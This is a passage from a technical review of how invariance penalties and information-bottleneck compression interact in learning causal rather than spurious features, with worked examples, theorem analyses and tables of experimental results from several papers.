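C also has to score better than the representation that keeps both features, which leaves 0.511 bits, 0.300 fewer than C. This requires λ to exceed 0.300/0.0123, or about 24. Without compression, this higher threshold applies, because keeping both features gives a better prediction and a smaller penalty than keeping S alone.

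The next table repeats the calculation for other error rates of S, with C always wrong 25% of the time.

| Error rates of S in the two environments | Advantage of S over C in bits | Penalty on S in bits | λ for C to beat S | λ for C to beat both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.25 | 0.201 | 0.0610 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.201 | 0.0144 | 14 | 24 |
| 0.14 and 0.16 | 0.201 | 0.0006 | 356 | 620 |
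| 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.201 | 0 | none | none |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.699 | 0.0012 | 562 | 582 |

S has the same average error in the first four rows, so its advantage is constant. Only the difference between the environments changes, and the penalty shrinks roughly with the square of that difference.

In the last row, both error rates are a tenth of their benchmark values. The advantage of S grows by a factor of 3.5 and the penalty falls by a factor of 11.6, so the required weight rises fortyfold. The penalty cannot exceed H(Y|S), because E cannot remove more uncertainty about Y than remains once S is known. It therefore goes to zero as S approaches a perfect predictor of Y.

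IRMv1 behaves similarly. With the best classifier for the pooled data, the slope for S is −0.087 in one environment and 0.087 in the other, so the average squared slope is 0.0075. S has an advantage of 0.140 nats over C, so the penalty weight must exceed about 19 for C alone to beat S alone. If S's error rates in the two environments are 0.01 and 0.02, the weight must exceed about 1,100.

These figures assume that the encoder keeps or drops whole features. A noisy encoder could add a faint copy of S to C, which lowers both the gain and the penalty. Such a copy continues to improve the objective until λ reaches

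(mean correlation of S with Y / standard deviation of that correlation across environments)².

In the benchmark, the correlations are 0.8 and 0.6, so the limit is (0.7/0.1)² = 49. At error rates of 0.01 and 0.02, the limit is 9,409. A penalty weight just large enough to make an all-or-nothing encoder drop S can therefore leave a partial copy of S in a noisy encoder.

Lin and colleagues prove that their method selects exactly the causal features if λ lies within a certain range. The range has an upper end because real classifiers only come within some error of the lowest possible loss, and λ multiplies that error. With perfect classifiers there is no upper end, and the lower end in the running example is 1/0.0123, or about 81. This is higher than 24 because the proof allows for a spurious feature that removes all uncertainty about the label. If the classifiers' loss can exceed the minimum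 by 0.0002 bits, the range is 87 to 123. At about 0.0003 bits, no λ meets the proof's conditions, but the method might still select C in practice because those conditions are sufficient, not necessary, for a given λ to work.

### When no weight is large enough

If S is wrong 15% of the time in both training environments, knowing E does not improve predictions made from either feature. The penalty on S is then zero, whatever the value of λ, but S's relation to the label may still reverse in the test environment. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that if some spurious feature has the same relation to the label however one divides the training data, adding it to the causal features improves prediction without adding to the penalty.

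Several spurious features can together cause the same problem even if how predictive each one is varies across environments. If one becomes more predictive from the first environment to the second while another becomes less so, some combination of the two may be equally predictive in both. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* calls such combinations pseudo-invariant features. Citing earlier work on linear models, it explains that each additional environment can rule out roughly one spurious feature, so some combination may survive when there are fewer environments than spurious features.

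The penalty can also fail when the error rate of C varies between environments. Suppose one hospital's labels are less reliable than another's, so that C is wrong 20% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other. The average is still 25%, but the penalty on C is now 0.0097 bits, not much less than the 0.0144 bits for S. C beats S only if λ exceeds 43, but a constant representation, which carries no penalty, beats C once λ exceeds 19.5, so no value of λ selects C. With error rates of 24% and 26%, any λ between about 14 and 490 would select C, so the method can tolerate a small difference in label noise.

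### The theorem for partially informative causal features

Ahuja and colleagues proved that IB-IRM works for some regression problems in which S carries extra information about the label. This is the second part of the theorem whose first part covers fully informative features. Its assumptions are:

- The label is w·C plus noise. The vector w is the same in every environment, and the noise has mean zero, bounded variance and no dependence on C.
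- The input X has d dimensions and is an invertible linear mixture of C and S.
- In at least one training environment, the noise in the label is correlated with S.
- There are more than 2d training environments, and they are in linear general position. Roughly, their correlations have to differ enough that no environment merely repeats what the others show.
- The loss is the squared error, and the risk threshold r lies between the variance of the noise and the variance of the label.

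Under these assumptions, every solution of IRM and IB-IRM has a risk no higher than the largest noise variance in any environment, and no predictor can guarantee a lower risk. Ordinary training and IB-ERM fail because S helps predict the noise.

The proof does not use compression. With so many different environments, only two linear predictors satisfy the invariance constraint: the one that uses C correctly and the one that always outputs zero. The risk threshold excludes the zero predictor, so the entropy term has only one candidate left. (The theorem as stated also allows r to equal the variance of the label. The zero predictor would then qualify and win on entropy, so the inequality has to be strict, as it is in the proof.)

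The theorem shows that adding compression does no harm if invariance is an exact constraint. It doesn't show that compression helps, or that it is harmless when both terms are penalties in a weighted sum. The theorem also requires many environments, at least five for two features and 513 for an input with 256 dimensions.

### An example that needs both terms

Ahuja and colleagues also give an example with three binary features in which neither invariance nor compression is enough on its own. The label is a copy of C with random errors. One spurious feature, S₁, is a copy of the label whose error rate varies between environments. The other, S₂, is a copy of C with a constant error rate.

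In the next table, C and S₁ have the same rates as in the running example, and S₂ is a copy of C with a 10% error rate.

| Representation | Entropy in bits | Information about the label in bits | Invariance penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0.189 | 0 |
| S₂ | 1 | 0.119 | 0 |
| C and S₂ | 1.469 | 0.189 | 0 |
| S₁ | 1 | 0.390 | 0.0144 |
| C and S₁ | 1.910 | 0.489 | 0.0123 |
| All three | 2.379 | 0.489 | 0.0123 |

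Compression alone selects S₁ over C, as in the running example. An exact invariance constraint rules out every representation that contains S₁, but it allows one that contains both C and S₂. Once C is known, S₂ adds no information about the label in any environment, so there is no variation to detect. This would be true even if the error rate of S₂ changed between environments.

A classifier that uses C and S₂ can give the right probability for all four combinations seen in training and still put some weight on S₂, as in the earlier two-feature example. A new value of S₂ could then make its prediction wrong. Compression removes S₂ because S₂ adds 0.469 bits of entropy but no information about the label. This leaves only C, provided the risk threshold is strict enough to rule out a classifier that uses S₂ alone.

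Ahuja and colleagues extend the example to several features of each kind, for an encoder that selects features without mixing them. Two training environments are enough in this case if the error rate of the label's copies differs between them. If S₁ had the same error rate in both, it would satisfy the constraint too. The result also requires the constraint to hold exactly.

### How the two weights compete

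In the weighted objective, the compression setting affects how much invariance is needed. With β as before, the quantity to minimise is

H(Z) − β × [I(Z;Y) − λ I(Y;E|Z)].

The next table gives the smallest λ at which this objective selects C alone in the running example, where S has error rates of 0.1 and 0.2.

| β | Smallest λ that selects C alone |
|---|---|
| No compression | 24 |
| 20 | 21 |
| 10 | 17 |
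| 6 | 14 |
| 5 | None |

Moderate compression helps because it increases the penalty for keeping both features. It cannot lower the requirement below 14, because C and S take 1 bit each and compression favours neither. Below β = 5.3, the compression penalty for keeping C exceeds its predictive benefit, even without competition from S. An invariance penalty can reduce the benefit of keeping S, but it never increases the benefit of keeping C, so no λ restores C in this range.

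When C takes more bits to encode than S, compression can raise the required penalty weight λ. Suppose the causal information is the exclusive-or of two bits and the encoder has to keep both. The pair then takes 1 bit more than S, and λ has to exceed 14 + 70/β for the pair to beat S alone. At β = 11, just above the point at which the pair is worth keeping, this threshold is about 20.

Experiments suggest that the balance is hard to find. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* reports tests on rotated handwritten digits with a linear classifier. At λ = 100, making compression ten times stronger cut accuracy from 95.1% to 61.1%. At the weaker compression setting, raising λ from 1 to 100 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The stronger setting corresponds to β = 1,000, far above the thresholds in the running example. One possible reason is that the method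 penalises an upper bound on I(X;Z), which can be much larger than I(X;Z).

Adding the invariance penalty can also undo the benefit of compression. In an artificial cow-and-camel problem with fully informative causal features and six training environments, Ahuja and colleagues measured an error of 2% for IB-ERM and 43% for IB-IRM. With three environments, both methods had an error close to zero. In theory the extra constraint should be harmless, because C satisfies it. Ahuja and colleagues tuned each method with 20 random trials, although IB-IRM has one more weight to tune. They found a similar gap on photographs, where they had not tuned the weights, and suggested that better tuning would let IB-IRM put more weight on compression.

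Accuracy on held-out training data is a poor guide for choosing λ, just as it is for choosing β. In the running example, switching from S to C raises the training error from 15% to 25%, so selecting λ by this accuracy favours a value too small to remove S.

### How reliably IRMv1 detects a spurious feature

A small IRMv1 penalty does not prove that a representation is invariant. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, showed that a low training loss is enough to make it small. Suppose the total loss over the training environments is at most δ, and the slope with respect to w changes at a rate of at most L. Then in every training environment

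slope² ≤ 2Lδ.

Because the loss cannot fall below zero, a predictor with almost no loss must have an almost flat slope in w, whichever features it uses. If the slope were steep and changed only slowly, a change in w would make the loss negative.

This matters most when the training environments are similar and S predicts well in all of them. Large networks add to the problem because they can memorise the training labels. In the running example, label noise keeps a classifier on C and S from reaching a very low loss, but a large network can reach one by memorising individual images. The penalty then vanishes at any λ. Yoshida and Slavakis cite earlier studies in which large networks met the zero-slope condition but still relied on spurious features. They also cite studies in which variants of IRM often did no better than well-tuned ordinary training.

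One proposed penalty exaggerates the differences between environments. It is a weighted sum of the values from each environment, with weights that add up to 1 but can be negative, chosen to make the sum as large as possible. With two environments and a lower limit of −1 on each weight, it doubles the larger value and subtracts the smaller. A second version adds the variance of the values across environments.

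To make this extrapolation possible, they square each example's slope before averaging, whereas IRMv1 averages first. When labels are noisy, this change also penalizes C. In the running example, IRMv1 gives C a penalty of zero because the slopes of correct and incorrect examples cancel. Squared slopes can't cancel, so the new value for C is 0.226 in both environments, compared with 0.278 and 0.489 for S. Extrapolation with a limit of −1 turns these into 0.23 for C and 0.70 for S. The new penalty clearly separates the features, but giving it a large weight also makes a classifier on C less confident.

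### Penalising H(Z|Y)

Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, combine IRM with a different compression term, H(Z|Y). Unlike H(Z), this term does not penalise bits that concern the label. Their method minimises

IRMv1 loss + c × H(Z|Y),

where c is the weight of the new term. They prove that the right limit on H(Z|Y) recovers C, under these assumptions:

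- C and S are independent given the label.
- H(C|Y) is smaller than H(S|Y).
- The representation is a weighted sum aC + bS, and C, S and the sum each have a variance of 1 given the label, so that a² + b² = 1.
- The invariance step always returns a sum of this form.

The proof relies on a known inequality for sums of independent variables, which gives

H(aC + bS|Y) ≥ H(C|Y) + b² × [H(S|Y) − H(C|Y)].

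Since the bracket is positive, any weight on S raises the entropy above H(C|Y), so a limit of exactly H(C|Y) forces b to be zero. But setting this limit requires knowing the entropy of a feature the method has not yet found.

The independence assumption holds if the label causes S and nothing else connects S to C, as in the running example. It can fail if C causes S directly. For example, if the label is C with 25% of its values flipped and S is C with 10% flipped, C and S share 0.412 bits once the label is known. Without label noise, the label determines a binary C, so independence holds.

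The second assumption fails in the running example. In the pooled training data, H(C|Y) is 0.811 bits and H(S|Y) is 0.610 bits, so the same argument with the roles of C and S reversed shows that S has the lowest entropy. This happens whenever the average error rate of S is below 25%, which is exactly when S is the better predictor. Nguyen and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 17.5% on the coloured digits from which the example comes. The other methods in their comparison did no better than 18.4%, so the result does not show that the entropy term in particular caused the low accuracy.

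For continuous features, the second assumption has little to do with prediction. All distributions in the proof have a variance of 1 given the label, and the Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with that variance. The assumption therefore requires C to be further from Gaussian than S. If both features are Gaussian given the label, their entropies are equal and the assumption cannot hold, however well either feature predicts the label.

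The weight c also limits how much of C the encoder can keep. Since H(Z|Y) equals H(Z) + H(Y|Z) − H(Y), adding c × H(Z|Y) to the average prediction loss has the same effect as a bottleneck with β = 1 + 1/c. Nguyen and colleagues tried powers of ten from c = 0.1 to 10,000 on the coloured digits. This gives β = 11 at c = 0.1, β = 2 at c = 1, and 1.1 or less at larger values. Only c = 0.1 puts β above 5.3, the level an all-or-nothing encoder needs to keep C in the running example.

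## What experiments with trained models show

Researchers who train networks with a bottleneck penalty usually minimise a substitute for entropy or mutual information, because both are hard to estimate when a representation has hundreds of continuous units. The substitute can rank two features in a different order than the original quantity would.

### Variance and divergence in place of entropy

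IB-ERM and IB-IRM use variance as the substitute for information because it gives an upper bound. If Gaussian noise of variance s is added to a representation of variance v, the noisy version carries at most ½ log₂(1 + v/s) bits about the original. Reducing v lowers this bound, but the actual information may be far below it.

For example, we can compare a coin flip between −10 and 10 with six equally likely points at ±2, ±3 and ±4. The ceilings in the table are for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

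| Feature | Entropy in bits | Variance | Ceiling in bits | Variance after scaling the smallest absolute value to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, ±10 | 1 | 100 | 6.6 | 1 |
| Six points | 2.6 | 9.7 | 5.0 | 2.4 |

The raw variance and the ceiling both favour the six points, even though these have more entropy. The last column favours the feature with less entropy. It is more relevant to a penalty on the network's output, because a classifier needs outputs some distance from zero to reach a low loss and can rescale either feature to get them.

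A variance penalty on a hidden layer is harder to interpret, because the network can lower the variance without discarding anything by shrinking that layer's activations and enlarging the next layer's weights. The penalty then probably works by changing which features the network learns first. The theorems of Ahuja and colleagues concern the output, but in their experiments on coloured digits they penalised the layer before the output because the penalty was much more effective there.

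Variational methods replace I(X;Z) with the average divergence between the encoder's distribution p(z|x) and a fixed prior, usually a standard Gaussian. This average exceeds I(X;Z) by the divergence between the overall distribution of Z and the prior. If the encoder adds noise of variance 1, the average divergence in bits is 0.72 times the mean square of the encoder's outputs before noise is added. That gives 72 bits for the coin flip and 7 bits for the six points, so this measure also ranks the two features in the wrong order unless the network rescales them.

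### Three linear tests with known features

Ahuja and colleagues first tested their methods with linear models on three artificial problems from an existing benchmark set. The causal feature C and the spurious feature S are known in these problems, so the methods can be compared with an oracle, a model trained on data where S is uncorrelated with the label.

1. In Example 1, a regression problem, C causes the label and the label's components cause S. The noise differs between environments, and C is only partially informative.
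2. Example 2 is a cow-and-camel problem in which C is fully informative. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of cases in the first three environments. The background features are also a hundred times larger than the animal features.
3. In Example 3, the label causes both features. The average position of C for each label is the same everywhere, but the average position of S is drawn at random for each environment. Within a single environment, S predicts the label almost without error, and so slightly better than C.

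The table gives the mean squared error for Example 1 and the share of wrong predictions for the other two, averaged over 50 random datasets.

| Test | Environments | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 | 13.36 | 12.96 | 11.15 | 11.68 | 10.42 |
| Example 1 | 6 | 33.74 | 32.03 | 23.04 | 25.66 | 22.21 |
| Example 2 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
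| Example 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Example 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Compression helps most in Example 2, as the theory for fully informative features predicts. Rotating the inputs so that each one mixes C and S barely changes IB-ERM's results.

In Example 1, compression alone makes almost no difference. If all variables have mean zero and the penalty applies to the output f, the objective is the average of (Y − f)² + γf², where γ is the penalty weight. The ordinary least-squares prediction divided by 1 + γ minimizes this objective. The penalty therefore shrinks the weights on C and S by the same factor and can't remove either feature.

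In Example 3, every method fails with three environments. With six, it is harder for one rule based on S to fit them all, and the invariance penalty helps more than compression does. The improvement from compression alone (0.33 to 0.26) is uncertain because both figures have a standard deviation of about 0.2 across datasets.

### How quickly compression removes a spurious feature

A model that would eventually ignore S may still rely on it when training stops. Ahuja and colleagues studied this in their two-bit example, where C equals the label and S agrees with C with probability p. Code all three variables as −1 or 1 and let the model output aC + bS. With exponential loss and a variance penalty, the objective is

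p e^(−a−b) + (1 − p) e^(−a+b) + γ[a² + b² + 2(2p − 1)ab].

Both slopes are zero when b = 0 and e^(−a) = 2γa. For p below 1 this is the only minimum, so the penalised model eventually gives S no weight, whatever the value of γ.

Without the penalty, the weight on S (b) settles at ½ ln[p/(1 − p)], which is 1.1 for p = 0.9, rather than returning to zero. The weight on C (a) keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of training time, so the ratio b/a tends to zero, but very slowly.

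Their theorem says that gradient descent with the penalty brings the ratio below any chosen ε within a time of

a / [2(1 − p)ε],

where a is the final weight on C. For p = 0.9, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.58, the ratio is at most 0.001 by then, whereas ordinary training still has a ratio of at least 0.09.

The time limit has 1 − p in its denominator, so it grows as S becomes more predictive. This is only an upper bound, but the slopes near the minimum also imply slower training, because the excess weight on S decays exponentially there at a rate of 2(1 − p)(e^(−a) + 2γ). If S disagrees with C in 1% of cases instead of 10%, this last stage of training takes about ten times as long. If S never disagrees, the penalty determines only the sum of the two weights, and any split between C and S is optimal.

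S has an entropy of 1 bit for every p, so only its predictive strength makes it disappear more slowly. C does not disappear in this example.

### When the causal feature has more entropy

Deng and Jia designed three tests, two of which give C more entropy than S. They also varied each feature's margin, which is how far its values lie from the boundary between the two labels. Margin matters because gradient descent tends to favour features that separate the labels widely.

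Example 2 of Ahuja and colleagues and Example 2 of Deng and Jia are different datasets. IB-ERM has an error of about 0 on the first and 0.50 on the second. Deng and Jia's Example 1 is the cow-and-camel problem, changed so that the background matches the animal in every training case.

In the new Example 2, S causes C. Each coordinate of S is close to −5 or 5, and C equals S plus a smaller random shift and some noise. In the new Example 3, the label causes S, and C's values are about ten times further from the boundary than S's. S separates the training labels in all three tests.

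The next table shows the share of wrong predictions with three training environments, averaged over five random datasets. Deng and Jia tested each method with three random settings, then with ten, and chose between settings using 20 test samples.

| Test | Larger margin | Higher entropy | Settings tried | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | S | S | 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
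| Example 1 | S | S | 10 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Example 2 | About equal | C | 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Example 2 | About equal | C | 10 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Example 3 | C | C | 3 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Example 3 | C | C | 10 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Margin explains much of the variation in the ERM column. ERM relies on the background in Example 1, where S has the larger margin, and makes far fewer errors in Example 3, where C has the larger margin. A variance penalty penalizes reliance on C in Example 3, because the large values that help gradient descent find C also give it more than a hundred times the variance of S.

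The rows with ten settings are the clearest experimental evidence that compression can make a model discard its causal feature. In Examples 2 and 3, IRM predicts almost perfectly and ordinary training does much better than guessing, but adding the compression penalty to ordinary training raises its error to 0.50. The same happens with one environment and with six. The comparison is less clear when the inputs of Example 2 are rotated, because ordinary training then has an error of 0.50 even without the penalty.

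The tests mostly covered fairly strong compression. Ahuja and colleagues drew the penalty weight from 1 − 10^u, with u uniform between −2 and 0, and Deng and Jia used the same search ranges. Half of all draws from this distribution exceed 0.9 and only 2.3% fall below 0.1, so even ten draws have only about a one in five chance of including a weight below 0.1. The results therefore don't show whether a weak penalty would have preserved C.

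Deng and Jia's own method asks a person to label a few altered examples. Its error in Example 2 is 0.00 with either three or ten settings, while its error in Example 3 falls from 0.11 with three settings to 0.01 with ten. Deng and Jia attribute the remaining failures to the use of variance and note that some runs reached zero error.

The entropy ranking in Example 1 also depends on the kind of entropy used. Both features consist of about one bit plus a little noise, and the noise is equally large relative to each. C has the lower entropy only because its values are smaller. Shrinking a continuous variable's values a hundredfold lowers its entropy by log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits per coordinate.

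### A background that always matches

Deng and Jia also ran Example 1 with the original match rates of 95% to 99%. This changes the strength of S, the background's type, but changes its entropy by less than 0.02 bits in each of the three environments. They tested a linear classifier both on its own and with an extra linear layer in front.

| Model | Background matches | ERM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
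| Classifier only | Always | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Classifier only | 95–99% | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With extra layer | Always | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| With extra layer | 95–99% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Compression recovers C when S disagrees with it in a few examples, but only partly when the two always agree. This fits the two-bit theory, in which the objective favors neither feature when they always agree. Compression still reduces the error in that case, so these results do not show it discarding C. C is also perfectly predictive here, unlike in the running example.

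In one comparison, adding a second linear layer has a larger effect than the penalty. The added layer lowers the error of ordinary training from 0.45 to 0.00, although two linear layers can represent only the same functions as one. Deng and Jia do not explain this. The result suggests that findings from one architecture may not carry over to another, even when both can learn the same rules.

### Coloured digits and photographs

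Ahuja and colleagues used two versions of the coloured digits. In one, the task is to name the digit, and each digit has its own colour. In one training environment every image shows its digit's colour, while in the other a tenth of the images get a random colour. All colours in the test images are random. C is fully informative because the colour depends only on the digit.

The other version is the two-class problem behind the running example, in which S is the better predictor.

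They also tested two sets of photographs. One contains camera-trap images from the collection of Beery and colleagues, with one location held out for testing. The other, based on the COCO photograph collection, shows objects on coloured backgrounds. In 80% of the training images, the background is the usual colour for that kind of object. The test images have background colours absent from training.

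The table gives test accuracy in percent, including the results of Deng and Jia on their own version of the running example.

| Test | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits, colour follows digit | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Two classes, colour follows label, tuned on test data | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Same images, tuned on training data | 17.2 | 17.7 | 16.5 | 18.4 |
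| Two classes, Deng and Jia | 9.9 | 9.9 | 20.4 | 43.8 |
| Camera traps | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| Objects on coloured backgrounds | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

On the ten digits, the compression penalty raises accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, which closes less than a third of the gap to an oracle that reaches 99.0%. Tuning on the training environments gives almost the same result as tuning on the test environment, so the gain does not depend on access to test data.

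IB-ERM's 50.2% is almost exactly what a model would score on two classes if it ignored the image, even though it is far higher than 16.8%. The standard deviation over thirty runs was 0.5 percentage points. Compression most likely made the network discard both features. A model that follows colour scores about 10% on these test images, so anyone who tunes on test data will choose a model that has learned nothing over one that follows colour.

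The choice of penalty weights made this outcome more likely. Ahuja and colleagues tried 25 evenly spaced values between 0.1 and 18,000, so the next value after 0.1 was about 750. They would have missed any useful value between those two. For IB-IRM they tried five values for each penalty, about 4,500 apart.

Adding compression to IRM raised accuracy from 67.0% to 67.7%, with a standard deviation of nearly two points for each method. Almost all of the benefit here comes from the invariance penalty, and it depends on tuning with test data. When Ahuja and colleagues tuned on the training environments instead, no method exceeded 20%, even when they set aside more data for tuning.

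In Deng and Jia's version, ordinary training and IB-ERM both have an accuracy of 9.94%, with a standard deviation of 0.28. This accuracy is close to the 10% that colour alone would give. The penalty therefore left the model's reliance on colour unchanged, but accuracy does not show whether the representation still contained the digit's shape. A model that keeps only S can make the same predictions as one that keeps both features, as in the running example.

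IB-IRM's 43.8% is also hard to interpret, because its standard deviation is 12.5 points and guessing would score higher. Some runs may have learned the shape, or compression may have made most runs discard the colour and learn little else. Deng and Jia's method reached 60.0% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, which a model that ignores the image could not do.

The two papers' oracle accuracies are not comparable. Ahuja and colleagues report 70.4% for a network trained on images whose colour is unrelated to the label. Deng and Jia report 84.7% for a network trained and tested in the same environment, where colour still helps predict the label. A model that used only the digit's class could not exceed 75%.

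IB-ERM gained about seven points on camera-trap photographs and nine on object photographs. The camera-trap result comes from one test location and three runs, and the standard deviation for ordinary training was 4.4 points. These gains fit the view that human labels depend only on the object. They provide little evidence about cases where the background predicts the label better than the object does, because neither experiment varied how predictive the background was relative to the object.

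### Better calibration without better accuracy

Other evidence favours compression. In *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, Yoshida and Naganuma (2024) compared IB-IRM with ordinary training and four other versions of IRM. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right in 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. The expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

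A model that uses only stable features should be equally overconfident in every environment, so its calibration error should vary little between them. On the two-class coloured digits, increasing the weight of the bottleneck penalty improved both accuracy and calibration in the test environment. With a large weight, the calibration errors in the training and test environments became nearly equal.

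That result has two possible explanations, as the running example shows. Suppose a model follows S and has a confidence of 0.85, its average accuracy in training. Its calibration error is 0.05 in each training environment and 0.75 at test, where its accuracy is 0.1. A model that uses only C can be perfectly calibrated everywhere, with a confidence and accuracy of 0.75. But a model that ignores the input and assigns each label a probability of one half is also perfectly calibrated everywhere.

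Accuracy in the training environments would help to show whether a network has switched from colour to shape or only relies less on colour. For the basic IRM penalty, Yoshida and Naganuma found that training and test accuracy moved almost symmetrically around 50% as training went on. If the network had switched to shape, both should have approached 75%. The symmetry is closer to what one would expect if the network only relied less on colour.

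The experiments also included rotated digits and two collections of images in different styles or from different sources. The environments in these datasets differ in appearance, but the link between a spurious feature and the label does not reverse.

| Average over three datasets | ERM | Basic IRM | IB-IRM | IRM Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 77.4% | 78.1% | 76.8% | 76.7% |
| Variance of calibration error between environments | 13.4 | 31.1 | 9.4 | 9.2 |

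IRM Game, which trains a separate classifier in each environment and averages them, had slightly lower variance than IB-IRM on this measure, though IB-IRM had the lowest variance on two related measures. Most of IB-IRM's advantage over ordinary training came from one of the two image collections. On the other, which contains photographs, drawings and paintings, IB-IRM's calibration varied slightly more than it did with ordinary training.

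Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training early to compare calibration at equal accuracy, so the similar accuracies should not count against IB-IRM. The study shows that compression can make a model's confidence more consistent, but it does not test whether the model keeps C when S is the better predictor.

### Compression without a bottleneck penalty

A network can learn a compressed representation even without a penalty on I(X;Z). In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) trained models to separate odd from even digits after adding a small white patch to the even ones. They used a mathematical model of infinitely wide networks that let them calculate an upper bound on I(X;Z).

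When every even digit had the patch, I(X;Z) rose early in training and then fell sharply. The loss on clean images began to increase at about the time I(X;Z) began to fall. When only some of the even digits had the patch, I(X;Z) fell much less. The larger the share of even digits with the patch, the lower the final value of I(X;Z).

Changing the share of patched images changes both the strength of S and its entropy. The following values assume that half the digits are even.

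| Even digits with the patch | Entropy of the patch in bits | Information about the label in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.811 | 0.311 |
| 80% | 0.971 | 0.610 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The measured I(X;Z) falls as the patch becomes more reliable, even though the patch itself takes more bits to encode. A likely reason is that the network keeps less information about everything else, including the digit's shape. But Adnan and colleagues did not measure the information about shape separately, and their measured I(X;Z) is an upper bound, which can fall by more than the true value.

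Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found the opposite association in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. They trained several kinds of network with different learning rates, which set the size of the steps gradient descent takes. Up to the point where training became unstable, larger steps gave higher accuracy on data without the spurious correlation and made the networks easier to compress. The pattern held for artificial data, coloured digits and photographs of faces.

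Compressibility has a different meaning in this study. A network is compressible if it stays accurate after many units are removed, or if a few large values describe its internal activity well. Neither criterion measures I(X;Z), the number of bits that Z carries about the input. A network with a few very precise units could be easy to prune and still have a high I(X;Z).

Barsbey and colleagues trace the effect to the exceptions, the training cases in which S points to the wrong label. Networks learn the simpler feature S first and get these cases wrong. Large steps make the outputs grow quickly, so the wrong predictions become very confident and dominate the loss. Suppose a model follows S and 2.5% of cases are exceptions, as in their coloured digits. When the log odds of the model's predicted label are 1, the exceptions account for about 10% of the total loss. When the log odds are 5, they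 account for 95%, and the gradient pushes the network strongly away from S.

This mechanism needs training examples whose labels S gets wrong, so it can't work when S predicts every training label. The causal features in these tests also predicted the label perfectly, and in that case the bottleneck theory also allows a compact representation to be causal. The study is therefore evidence against a general conflict between compactness and robustness, but it did not test a noisy C competing with a more accurate S.

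### Separating strength from simplicity

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied how strongly S predicted the label while keeping its entropy fixed. The inputs were strings of −1s and 1s. One group of positions determined C, which always equalled the label, and another determined S, which agreed with C with probability λ. The main rule for computing each feature was parity, the product of the values in its group. Parity over more positions is much harder for a network to learn, but the result is always a single bit, so a feature that is easier to learn doesn't necessarily take fewer bits to encode.

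When two-layer networks were trained on an unlimited supply of new examples, raising λ had little effect on how long they took to learn C up to a certain point, beyond which learning slowed abruptly. A simpler S also slowed learning, and even an S almost as complex as C caused a delay. The networks still eventually learned C perfectly at λ = 0.99. With limited data, slower learning led to worse final results.

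Qiu and colleagues also fitted a new final layer to find out what the representation contained. Separate groups of units had learned C and S, and the units for S remained after the network had fully learned C. Without a bottleneck penalty, a strong S therefore delayed the learning of C but did not replace C.

*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) later used these data to compare plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. It used three-layer networks and a rule that a network can learn in stages, one position after another. Networks trained with Adam had higher test accuracy, and their representations contained more of C and less of S. Those trained with plain gradient descent relied heavily on S.

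*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives separate mathematical measures of the correlation's strength and the simplicity of S. It measures strength by how much of S remains after the best linear prediction of S from C, so the correlation is strong if little remains in some direction. It measures simplicity by the largest variance of S in any direction. The paper also studies a penalty on the size of the weights, and finds that the penalty with the lowest test loss falls in a range where the model relies on S and a stronger penalty would increase that reliance. Tuning for ordinary accuracy can therefore favour S under this kind of regularisation too, although an information bottleneck penalises bits rather than the size of the weights.

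The next table compares the studies that bear on the strength of S.

| Study | What varies | Entropy of S | Penalty on the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues, two-bit theorem | Strength of S | Fixed at 1 bit | Variance |
| Deng and Jia, changed match rates | Strength of S, two levels | Almost fixed | Variance |
| Deng and Jia, three examples | Entropy, margin and causal direction | Varies | Variance |
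| Ahuja and colleagues, coloured digits | Number of classes, label noise and strength of S | About 3.3 bits or 1 bit | Variance |
| Adnan and colleagues | Strength of S | Rises from 0.81 to 1 bit | None |
| Qiu and colleagues | Strength and complexity of S | Fixed at 1 bit | None |

Only the first two rows combine a fixed or nearly fixed entropy with a bottleneck penalty, and in both C predicts the label perfectly. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the strength of S over a wide range under such a penalty while C was noisy. The two-class coloured digits would suit this test, because colour remains a single bit at any error rate. The test would require fitting a new classifier to the representation for each error rate and penalty weight, using images with random colours, to find out whether the representation still contained the digit's class.

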